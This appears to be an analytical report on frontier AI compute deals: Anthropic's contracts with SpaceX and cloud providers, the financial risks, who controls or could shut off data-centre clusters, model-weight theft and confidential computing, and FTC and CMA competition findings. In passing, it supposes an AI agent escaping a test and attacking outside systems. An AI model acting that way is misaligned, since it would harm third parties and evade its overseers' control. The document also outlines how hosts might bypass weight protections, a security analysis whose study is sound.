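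The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), repeated Reuters' figure of $518 billion. The SpaceX contract was then worth at most $84.5 billion, so the figure was out of date within a month.

Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion of contracts in 2026, because Global Data Center Hub found only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases at the end of 2025. Forlini therefore can't be right to date the $417 billion to the end of 2025.

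Mowshowitz gives a rounded total of $800 billion without a breakdown. Seven contracts totalling $630 billion, plus $150 billion for the later Google chips, would come to $780 billion, which rounds to $800 billion.

### The SpaceX contract

The total in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the sum of the original fees of $1.25 billion a month to May 2029. But after the first three months, either side could end the deal by giving 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would from then on never have owed more than the next three months' fees, about $3.75 billion, or 8 per cent of the total.

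The two companies have since made the contract much larger. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that Anthropic will now pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on the first of the two agreements, or before March 2027 on the second. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic is therefore committed to four months of fees on the first agreement and six on the second, a total of between $12 billion and $19 billion. Once either side can give notice on both agreements, the commitment falls to $9.3 billion, which is again about 8 per cent of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

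Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that the short notice period "was our request, not Anthropic's". In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because it would have had to publish the contracts if its business substantially depended on them.

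### When the supplier is also a rival

SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude, so Anthropic has given a rival the right to take back a large share of its compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX probably supplied less than half of Anthropic's compute, since short-term compute costs significantly more than long-term compute.

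Ninety days isn't long enough to replace that much capacity. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If SpaceX gave notice and other suppliers had no spare capacity, Anthropic could be short of compute for nine months or more.

According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if new data centres became harder to build, SpaceX could end its contract with Anthropic and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He thought building might become harder because newly elected Democratic governors could remove tax breaks and slow construction. The governor-elect of Texas had campaigned for a pause in approvals.

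A smaller increase seems more likely, because doubling the current price would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion a month. Anthropic could pay more than it earns by drawing on its savings, but not for long. Musk replied to Palihapitiya that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX's income will fall if compute becomes plentiful and cheap.

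SpaceX would also find Anthropic hard to replace. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX gets more than half of its revenue from these two customers' compute rentals. Google pays $920 million a month and, like Anthropic, can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Musk says Google wants more, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), but Google would have to more than quadruple its order to make up for losing Anthropic.

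These reasons would matter less if SpaceX decided that it needed the chips to catch up with Anthropic's models. Musk's public attacks on Claude add some risk (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). But SpaceX would be giving up about a third of its revenue to train models that earn far less.

The danger is probably greatest in the first nine months of 2027. Notice becomes possible early in the year, but nearly all the capacity in Anthropic's conditional contracts and the first buildings in Kentucky come after September. An exception is a gigawatt of AMD chips due in the first half of the year, which Cape Fear Advisors mention in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX's position weakens as these sites open. It will have built data centres that last much longer than its contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier.

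### What happens if a site is late

If the Kentucky campus were delayed, TeraWulf would lose up to $79 million a month in rent, on average, and would still have to pay its lenders. At its Lake Mariner campus, for example, interest at 7.75 per cent on $3.2 billion of debt comes to about $21 million a month.

The developer usually loses more than that. Parekh, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that getting its planned capacity a month earlier is worth $1.3 billion to Anthropic. The estimate depends on Anthropic being able to sell whatever it can run, as it has so far.

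Anthropic can fill a gap with short-term compute, but it has found this expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin mainly on short-term compute.

The right to cancel is only a partial remedy for late delivery. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies is arriving later than planned. If the delay affected Anthropic's share, Anthropic could cancel the missing part and owe Microsoft less, but it would have to find the same capacity elsewhere, probably at a higher price and with another long wait. A developer that needs the compute would normally rather wait for the late capacity than cancel.

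Delays are a greater financial risk for an AI company when different companies supply the building and the chips. If the Kentucky campus opened on time and the chips arrived six months late, Anthropic would pay TeraWulf almost $500 million for empty halls. If Anthropic rented from a cloud company like Amazon instead, the cloud company would bear the cost of the delay, because it supplies both.

Anthropic now warns investors that some suppliers depend on outside loans and guarantees. Without these, the suppliers might deliver late, charge more, deliver less or not deliver at all. Musk, who competes for customers with companies that earn money only from AI data centres, wrote in October that lenders had almost completely stopped lending to them. But the $63 billion loan for Broadcom's chips closed the next day, so lenders were still funding deals with a strong guarantor. Small neoclouds without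 one may find it much harder to borrow.

### Customers who can leave and buildings that last 20 years

Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which is 15 per cent of what it has to pay suppliers in the year after September.

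Anthropic offers businesses discounts if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. This would narrow the gap between its customers' commitments and its own, but businesses have little reason to commit for as long as Anthropic has. Its Broadcom chip leases last five years, its cloud contracts last seven to ten, and some of its building and power contracts last 20.

If demand fell in 2029, Anthropic could end its SpaceX contract within months, if it was still running, and could decline to replace its first Broadcom chips in the early 2030s. But it would owe rent on buildings into the late 2040s.

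Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Its purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started have grown roughly eightfold since then, so the plan is now harder to judge from outside. To cover $117 billion a year from late 2027, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 70 per cent from its current $68 billion. At the third quarter's pace, that would take less than five months, but if growth stopped, Anthropic would begin to lose money quickly.

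### Whether fixed payments make it harder to slow down

If a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer might want to pause training of more powerful ones. Critics worry that huge compute contracts make a pause too expensive. With a cancellable contract, a developer that trains less can also pay less. With a take-or-pay contract, it owes the money whether or not it uses the compute, so slowing down saves almost nothing, and it may lose the revenue growth it was relying on. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

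Anthropic could probably afford a pause of a year or so. If it stopped training in late 2026 and its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would fall about $3 billion short of its compute payments in the first year and $49 billion short each year after that. Its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments would run out around the middle of 2030, or sooner once salaries and other costs are included. This estimate excludes any money from its stock market listing. If half of its revenue disappeared, the money would run out in late 2028.

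The main question is therefore whether customers would stay, and Anthropic can improve its chances by moving capacity from training to serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Kahn puts that part at $2.4 billion, or 27 per cent. If the rest of the compute were equally suitable for serving customers, Anthropic could serve more than three times as much. It would need to sell only about 1.7 times as much at current prices to bring in $117 billion a year. Anthropic already switches many of its Amazon chips between training and serving every day, so the move is technically realistic.

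The weakness of this reply is that customers might not want an older model for long. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models were less impressive relative to competitors'. This is only one quarter of data, and he also mentions seasonal effects. A developer that stopped training for a year while others continued would probably fall much further behind.

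If all the leading developers slowed down together, nobody's model would fall behind, but they would all have spare training chips to use for serving customers. The price of running models could then drop sharply, and so could the revenue each developer was counting on. Lower prices would attract more use, though it is hard to say how much.

Developers could also sublet capacity. SpaceX has shown that this can be profitable by renting out computing capacity it built for Grok. But SpaceX owns most of its chips and can choose its tenants, while Anthropic's rights to sublet are mostly unpublished. Tenants for Trainium chips and TPUs would also be hard to find, because fewer companies know how to use them.

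Subletting has a worse drawback if the aim is safety, because the companies most able to use a gigawatt of AI chips are other frontier developers, and they might train the kind of model that Anthropic had decided not to. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would save Anthropic $37 billion a year, more than any other single step, but it has the same problem, since SpaceX could use the chips for Grok. Keeping the chips to serve customers or do safety research would save less money but be better for safety.

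Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to make such a choice. Anthropic tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, so shareholders might have to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But Anthropic would still owe its suppliers and landlords the full amount.

The prospectus suggests that competition is a bigger obstacle to a pause than the contracts are. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Anthropic would have much the same reason to keep training even if it could cancel every contract. The payments matter more once a pause has begun, because they limit how long a developer can wait for others to pause too.

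## Who runs the machines and who can cut them off

From early 2027, SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but SpaceX engineers could stop the machines in minutes. Who can stop a cluster or copy the models on it depends mostly on who runs the servers, and that is often neither the owner nor the developer.

### Ways to stop a campus

The landlord of a powered shell controls the doors, the electrical rooms and the cooling. Losing the cooling would stop the machines almost as fast as losing the power. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts. If the rack's share of the cooling loop held 200 litres of water and the chillers stopped, the water would warm by 10°C in about a minute. The servers would soon slow down and then shut down to prevent damage. A landlord has little reason to cut off a paying tenant, since it needs the rent to repay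 its lenders.

A utility can disconnect a site at the substation. Batteries then power the site for a few minutes, and diesel generators can take over for hours or days if the site has enough of them. At sites that rely on their own gas-fired power, as some of Anthropic's will, the companies that run the generators and the gas pipeline could cut the power instead.

The operator of the servers has the most precise control, because it can stop a single job without interrupting others. A landlord or utility can usually stop only a whole building or a large part of one. The operator can cancel a customer's credentials, block its network traffic or assign its machines to someone else. Each server also contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, which lets the operator switch the server off or reinstall its software remotely.

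Chip makers have a much slower form of control. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. If so, it can't turn off chips it has already sold, but it can withhold software updates and spare parts. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models reports that in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faulty chip memory another 72 times. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would have a fault each year, and engineers could get some of those working again without new parts. A cluster without spares would therefore shrink over several years. Missing security updates could become a problem sooner.

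Amazon and Google design their own chips and also run most of them, so they have both the chip maker's control and the operator's.

A company that owns chips only as an investment has very little direct control over them. The special-purpose company in Broadcom's $63 billion deal, for example, will own Anthropic's chips but won't run them, so it would need help from the operator, the landlord or a court to stop the machines.

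The developer can stop its own jobs, delete its data and withdraw its encryption keys, but on rented machines it can't prevent the operator from starting other jobs.

### Three ways to run a cluster

These abilities fall to different companies depending on the arrangement.

| Ability | Ordinary cloud rental | Dedicated cluster that the provider runs | Leased building where the developer runs its own servers |
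|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the halls | Provider | Provider, and the developer if the provider agrees | Developer, and the landlord under the terms of the lease |
| Cut power or cooling | Provider, its landlord if it has one, and the utility | Same as ordinary rental | Landlord and utility |
| Disable accounts | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Give the machines to another user | Provider, quickly | Provider, but it has to find a customer for a very large cluster | Developer |
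| Repair and update the servers | Provider | Provider | Developer, with parts and software from the chip maker |
| Read the servers' memory | Provider, unless the hardware prevents it | Same as ordinary rental | Developer, and possibly an intruder with physical access |

New Carlisle is an example of the middle arrangement. Amazon's engineers can disable Anthropic's accounts there just as they could in an ordinary data centre.

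Anthropic Direct falls between the second and third arrangements, because contractors such as Fluidstack run the sites. Their technicians can enter the halls and may also hold some of the administrator's credentials, though Anthropic hasn't published how it divides these. Anthropic is still in a stronger position than at New Carlisle, because Fluidstack has no competing model and Anthropic could in principle replace it with another contractor without moving the machines.

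Anthropic wants more sites of this kind. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that the company is in early talks to lease up to 1 GW as a direct tenant so that it can rely less on cloud providers. The landlord would be a developer majority-owned by Apollo, which also holds the equity in the company that owns Anthropic's first batch of Broadcom chips. Apollo could therefore end up with an interest in both the buildings and the chips Anthropic uses, but it would not be able to log in to the servers.

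### Whether a host could copy a model

The numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights, take up very little space compared with the campus that produced them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fill one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer it in 80 seconds.

Developers can encrypt the weights in storage and as they move between machines. But the chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the weights have to be readable while the model is running. On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor divides the machine among customers and can read all of their memory. A host with full administrator access could use the hypervisor to copy the weights.

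AWS redesigned its servers to make it much harder for employees to access customers' data. In its Nitro system, separate cards handle storage, networking and security, and AWS says that none of its employees can log in to the host or read a customer's memory. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that contradicted this claim. Nitro protects customers well against a dishonest employee, but less well against AWS itself, because AWS designs the hardware and writes its updates.

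Anthropic's own defences include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 100 megabits per second, copying the one-terabyte model would take 22 hours, which gives Anthropic time to notice. But a host could get around such a limit if it could read the memory directly or controlled the network equipment that enforces the limit.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments. Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought that such teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could probably get the weights from their own data centres. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and made no exceptions for its partners, but that he couldn't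 discuss particular partnerships. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because neither Anthropic nor its hosts publish the necessary details.

A cloud company that is able to steal a customer's model may still have little reason to do so. If Amazon stole Claude, it would risk much of the value of its stake in Anthropic and expose itself to an enormous lawsuit. Microsoft has even less reason to steal OpenAI's models, since it already has a licence to them. A spy or a bribed employee inside a cloud company seems a more realistic threat than theft ordered by its management.

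### What encryption in use protects

Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, aims to keep the host out of a server that it owns and runs. The processor encrypts a customer's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. It also measures the software started on the server and signs the result with a second key, which the chip maker can vouch for. The developer checks this signed report, a step called attestation, and sends the key that unlocks the model weights if the software is exactly what it expected.

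Nvidia's H100 has a confidential computing feature that encrypts data on its way from the processor to the AI chip and blocks the host from reading the chip's memory. OpenAI argued in 2024 that model weights should stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip, and Anthropic published a design for confidential inference with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025. It is unclear how much of either company's fleet works this way.

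The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware, which a host always has. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With such a key, a host could forge the signed report and trick a developer into sending the decryption key for its weights. Intel and AMD both say their products do not protect against this kind of physical attack. A host would still have to tamper with machines without its staff or the developer noticing, so the technology makes theft riskier and more expensive even when it doesn't prevent it.

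Attestation also requires the developer to trust the chip maker. It works fairly well when Nvidia vouches for a server that Oracle runs, because the two companies would have to cooperate to cheat the developer. It works less well for Trainium in Amazon's data centres or TPUs in Google's, where the company vouching for the hardware is also the host.

Even with perfect encryption, the host can see how much power the machines draw, when they are busy and how much data moves between them. This may be enough to tell a training run from customer traffic. Encryption also doesn't stop the host from switching the machines off.

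### What the published terms allow

Cloud companies' standard terms give them broad rights to suspend customers. AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer breaks the agreement, creates a security risk or could expose AWS to legal liability. The customer still owes fees during the suspension. Under Google Cloud's somewhat more lenient standard terms, Google asks a customer that breaks the acceptable-use policy to fix the problem, and can suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. Google can suspend the service immediately in some cases, such as when the customer's activity could harm other customers.

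Acceptable-use policies mostly ban things no frontier developer would plan to do, such as fraud or attacks on other people's computers, but a developer could break these policies by accident. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked an outside company's systems, the host might have grounds to suspend the account the agent was running in.

A developer that has promised to spend $110 billion can probably negotiate better terms than these. It would want more warning, time to fix a problem, and a rule that the host may suspend only the affected machines. The host has reason to agree because its investment in the site depends on the developer's payments. But it may insist on keeping the right to act immediately in an emergency, since an attack on its network could harm thousands of other customers.

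The negotiated terms are mostly secret. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October includes a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file.

Soon after SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't mention such a clause. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

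The contract probably doesn't contain a clause like this in Musk's words. His posts are an unreliable guide to it, as he also described a six-month lease that SpaceX's stock market filing didn't mention, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. A court would also struggle to apply a test as vague as harming humanity. But SpaceX runs the machines, so it could cut Anthropic off first and argue about the contract later.

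Musk has since given a more ordinary reason for taking the machines back. He wrote that SpaceX might need them if compute became very scarce, but would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX can already take the machines back in that case by ending the contract with 90 days' notice. A right to reclaim compute over harm would mainly let it act without that wait.

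### Customers that cloud companies have cut off

There seems to be no public case of a cloud company cutting off a frontier AI developer, but cloud companies have cut off other well-known customers.

The most famous case is Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the next day, because Parler wasn't removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued. It argued that AWS owed it 30 days' notice, but a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler returned with a different host about five weeks after the suspension.

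In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The company went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Two months later Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the military was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry. According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved its data elsewhere.

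A host can also cut off a customer by mistake. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google's staff had left one setting blank when they created the private cloud, so the system gave it a fixed term and deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper had backups with another provider, but its members couldn't use their accounts for about a week.

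These customers recovered because they could get their services back or move their data, and because ordinary servers were easy to find. A frontier developer could keep copies of its weights with several hosts, as Anthropic in effect does by running Claude on all three of the largest clouds. But it couldn't quickly replace hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so even a successful lawsuit might come too late to prevent most of the damage. Its main protection is that the host would suffer too. Parler was a minor customer for Amazon, whereas cutting off Anthropic would leave Amazon with an idle campus and a much less valuable stake in Anthropic.

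### Models that a cloud company resells

Developers have the least operational control when a cloud company sells their models through its own service. Businesses that use Claude through Amazon's service, Bedrock, send their requests to AWS, which runs the model and bills them.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS has a separate account in each region for each developer whose models it offers. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software needed to run it into that account. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developers have no access to them. Anthropic therefore can't see what Bedrock customers ask Claude or how it answers. AWS already has the model, because Anthropic delivered it.

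This protects customers' privacy, but it makes Anthropic depend on AWS to catch misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS may use automated systems to find violations of its own rules or the developer's. AWS says its operators normally have no access to customers' data, though it may store or review requests and answers in limited circumstances. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in a model, it could immediately stop serving the model from its own systems but would have to ask AWS to remove the copy on Bedrock. Their contract probably covers this, though the terms aren't public.

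Anthropic pays for the compute behind these Bedrock sales, but it may be unable to move the machines to research because AWS runs them. The daily switching between training and inference at Project Rainier shows that Anthropic can direct much of the compute it rents from Amazon, but not that it can direct Bedrock's machines. AWS could presumably assign those to whichever developer's model was in demand.

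Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic models resold by cloud companies used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It bases this on the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid those companies as their share of sales. If their share was 20 to 40 per cent, total sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, near the low end. At $1.8 billion, the share of compute would be closer to 18 per cent.

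Figures for the first half of 2026 also suggest a share in this range. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and serving customers accounted for about 27 per cent of its spending on compute. If every dollar of revenue required the same amount of compute, sales through the clouds would have accounted for about 13 per cent of that spending. Anthropic may have run some of the machines behind those sales itself. When Claude joined Microsoft's Foundry service in November 2025, for example, Anthropic operated the models and Microsoft handled access and billing. A developer can therefore sell through a cloud company and keep control of the machines, if the cloud company agrees.

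OpenAI has a weaker claim than Anthropic to the compute that runs its resold models. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, it pays for the compute, runs the machines and, since April 2026, has kept all the income. It therefore makes more sense to count this compute as Microsoft's.

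## Effects on rivals, smaller users and competition law

The company that controls a campus decides who can use it. In competition law, foreclosure means keeping something rivals need out of their reach, or tying up the customers they need to grow. A dedicated campus could do both. A start-up can't rent the gigawatt that Amazon has set aside for Anthropic, and smaller cloud companies can't compete for the $110 billion that Anthropic has already promised to Amazon.

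### How campuses could shut others out

The largest buyers order chips, transformers and grid connections years ahead. A developer that raises its first billion dollars in 2027 will be looking for machines in a year when AWS has said it probably won't have enough for its existing customers.

Suppliers that own part of a developer also have a reason to favour it. Suppose a rival of Anthropic's asked Amazon for $5 billion of computing a year, and Amazon could keep a third of that, about $1.7 billion, as profit. If the rival's success lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, Amazon would lose $2.4 billion on its stake, more than the first year's profit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models, so they have a second reason to keep a promising newcomer short of chips.

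The best evidence that smaller companies have lost out comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. One cloud company complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this was causing hoarding. A cloud company also wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts.

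A cloud company can borrow more easily against one ten-year contract than against a thousand monthly ones, so it builds for the customer that can sign for ten years. This can disadvantage smaller customers even if nobody intends to harm them.

### Why the largest developers still get chips

The suppliers have sold to nearly everyone who could pay. Amazon and Microsoft both rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI signed up with Google's cloud in 2025 and that Meta began signing large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave late that year. Google therefore supplies three of the main competitors to its own Gemini models.

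This suggests that the calculation about Amazon's stake is wrong to assume that a rival refused by Amazon would go without chips. If the rival can get them from Google or Oracle instead, Amazon loses the $1.7 billion and Anthropic still faces the same competitor. Refusing makes sense only if the other suppliers refuse too. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it has a similar reason to refuse, but it still rents to OpenAI and Meta.

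The five largest developers used less than half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, but this is a weaker defence of the campuses than it seems because most of the remainder wasn't for rent. Companies use some of it for their own services, such as choosing Instagram posts, and other customers hold much of the rest under long contracts. Rivals' access depends on how much capacity is uncommitted, and nobody seems to publish that figure.

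The companies in these examples can all promise billions of dollars. It is fairly clear that the leaders can't shut each other out, but that does little to help a company with fifty employees.

### Prices and waits for smaller customers

In late 2023, AI developers reported waiting months to rent chips from the major clouds. According to the FTC study, one told reporters that it was impossible to get any without an existing contract or advance payment. The shortage later eased and then returned, and hourly prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Microsoft was still turning customers away that September. There are no regular figures on how long small customers wait, so it is hard to say whether the shortage is as bad for them as it was in 2023.

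AWS sells short reservations of AI chips called Capacity Blocks, which suit customers that can't commit for years. In January 2026 it raised their prices by about 15 per cent. A server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. A team using eight of these servers for a month would pay about $232,000, or $30,000 more than before.

Large customers pay much less per chip. The FTC staff noted that Google publicly offered around 56 per cent off certain AI chips to customers that committed for three years, while according to an industry guide, 6 per cent was a reasonable discount for a company spending $1 million a year at AWS. Some cloud companies gave their partner developers much larger discounts than certain advertised ones. Discounts for size and commitment are normal in most industries, since they reflect a lower risk of idle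 machines. But a start-up that is unsure it will survive three years can't take a discount that requires a three-year commitment.

Universities have far less computing capacity. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that most could use between one and eight chips at a time. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s that year, which was large for a university. The New Carlisle campus has about 2,700 times the capacity of that cluster. Academics can still do a lot with a few chips. Khandelwal's team retrained a language model with a billion parameters on four of them in 18 days, though frontier models are at least hundreds of times larger.

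Neoclouds are an alternative for customers that the hyperscalers neglect. However, many neoclouds now also want long contracts with large developers, because their lenders ask for such contracts.

### Public supercomputers beside one campus

Governments offer researchers free or subsidised computing, mostly on national supercomputers. The table compares some of the largest of these machines with New Carlisle. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10²⁶ operations if a single project had the whole machine and ran it at a third of its rated speed.

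| Machine | Main AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 5,400 | 322 days |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200s | 10,800 | 163 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 24,000 | 73 days |
| Solstice, US (announced in October 2025) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | About 250,000 | 7 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 2 days |

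The three European machines together have about 5 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity. They also have to serve many projects at once, including climate and physics simulations. If 200 projects shared JUPITER equally, each would have 120 chips.

That is still enough to train a large language model. Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 per cent of 10²⁶. The universities published the model, its data and its training methods, which commercial developers rarely do. But Apertus was well behind the leading models when it came out.

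Other programmes mostly share out existing machines. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to cloud computing donated by companies, including some that build the campuses. India had gathered about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025 and rents them to start-ups and researchers for under a dollar an hour. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute.

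The UK government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would provide about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 per cent of what New Carlisle has today. Public programmes on this scale can help universities continue AI research and study frontier methods, but they are too small to support a national equivalent of OpenAI.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

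In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff used this material, which ran to September 2024, for the January 2025 study. They aggregated or blacked out much of it, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding describes. The staff didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law and left the effects on competition for a fuller analysis.

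The FTC staff found that the cloud companies' rights went beyond shares and revenue. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or keep a substantially better model for its own service. This restriction removes one of the main ways a developer could draw customers away from its cloud partner.

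Leaving a cloud partner was difficult for technical as well as contractual reasons. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Developers may also have to pay fees to move their data out of a cloud.

The findings on sensitive information are probably the most important for rivals. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and at least one partnership placed employees inside the other company. Smaller cloud companies lack this information about frontier AI development. Even without a partnership, developers that sell through a large cloud company let it see which models its customers prefer.

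Some of the study's details are out of date. Microsoft has since lost its exclusive rights over OpenAI's computing, which were the strictest terms in the study. Spending commitments, however, have grown. Anthropic's 2023 contract reportedly required it to spend $4 billion at AWS over five years, or $0.8 billion a year, while its current minimum averages $11 billion a year.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported only part of the FTC's study in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. Ferguson wrote that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. He became the FTC's chair three days later.

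### The UK test of "material influence"

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers. UK law lets it review deals that fall well short of a takeover. The lowest level of control is material influence, which means the ability to meaningfully affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is outright legal control. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

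A deal must also meet a size test. When the CMA examined Amazon and Anthropic, the target needed more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to act after a deal becomes public.

| Partnership | Decision | Influence found | Why the CMA couldn't go further |
|---|---|---|---|
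| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | The companies were below both size thresholds |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Google hadn't gained the lowest level of control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence | Microsoft hadn't moved up to de facto control |

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) says that supplying compute can itself create material influence if the developer comes to depend on the supplier. The CMA didn't have to decide whether Anthropic depended on Amazon that much, because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. Its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

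The Microsoft case was harder. It began after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, with Microsoft's support. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and that it influenced his return but did not drive it. OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to resign, also influenced his return.

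OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but Microsoft later acknowledged having had such influence since 2019. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control over OpenAI's compute. It did not find de facto control, partly because OpenAI had found new investors and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft. It also gave weight to changes the two companies made in January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, which let OpenAI get more compute elsewhere.

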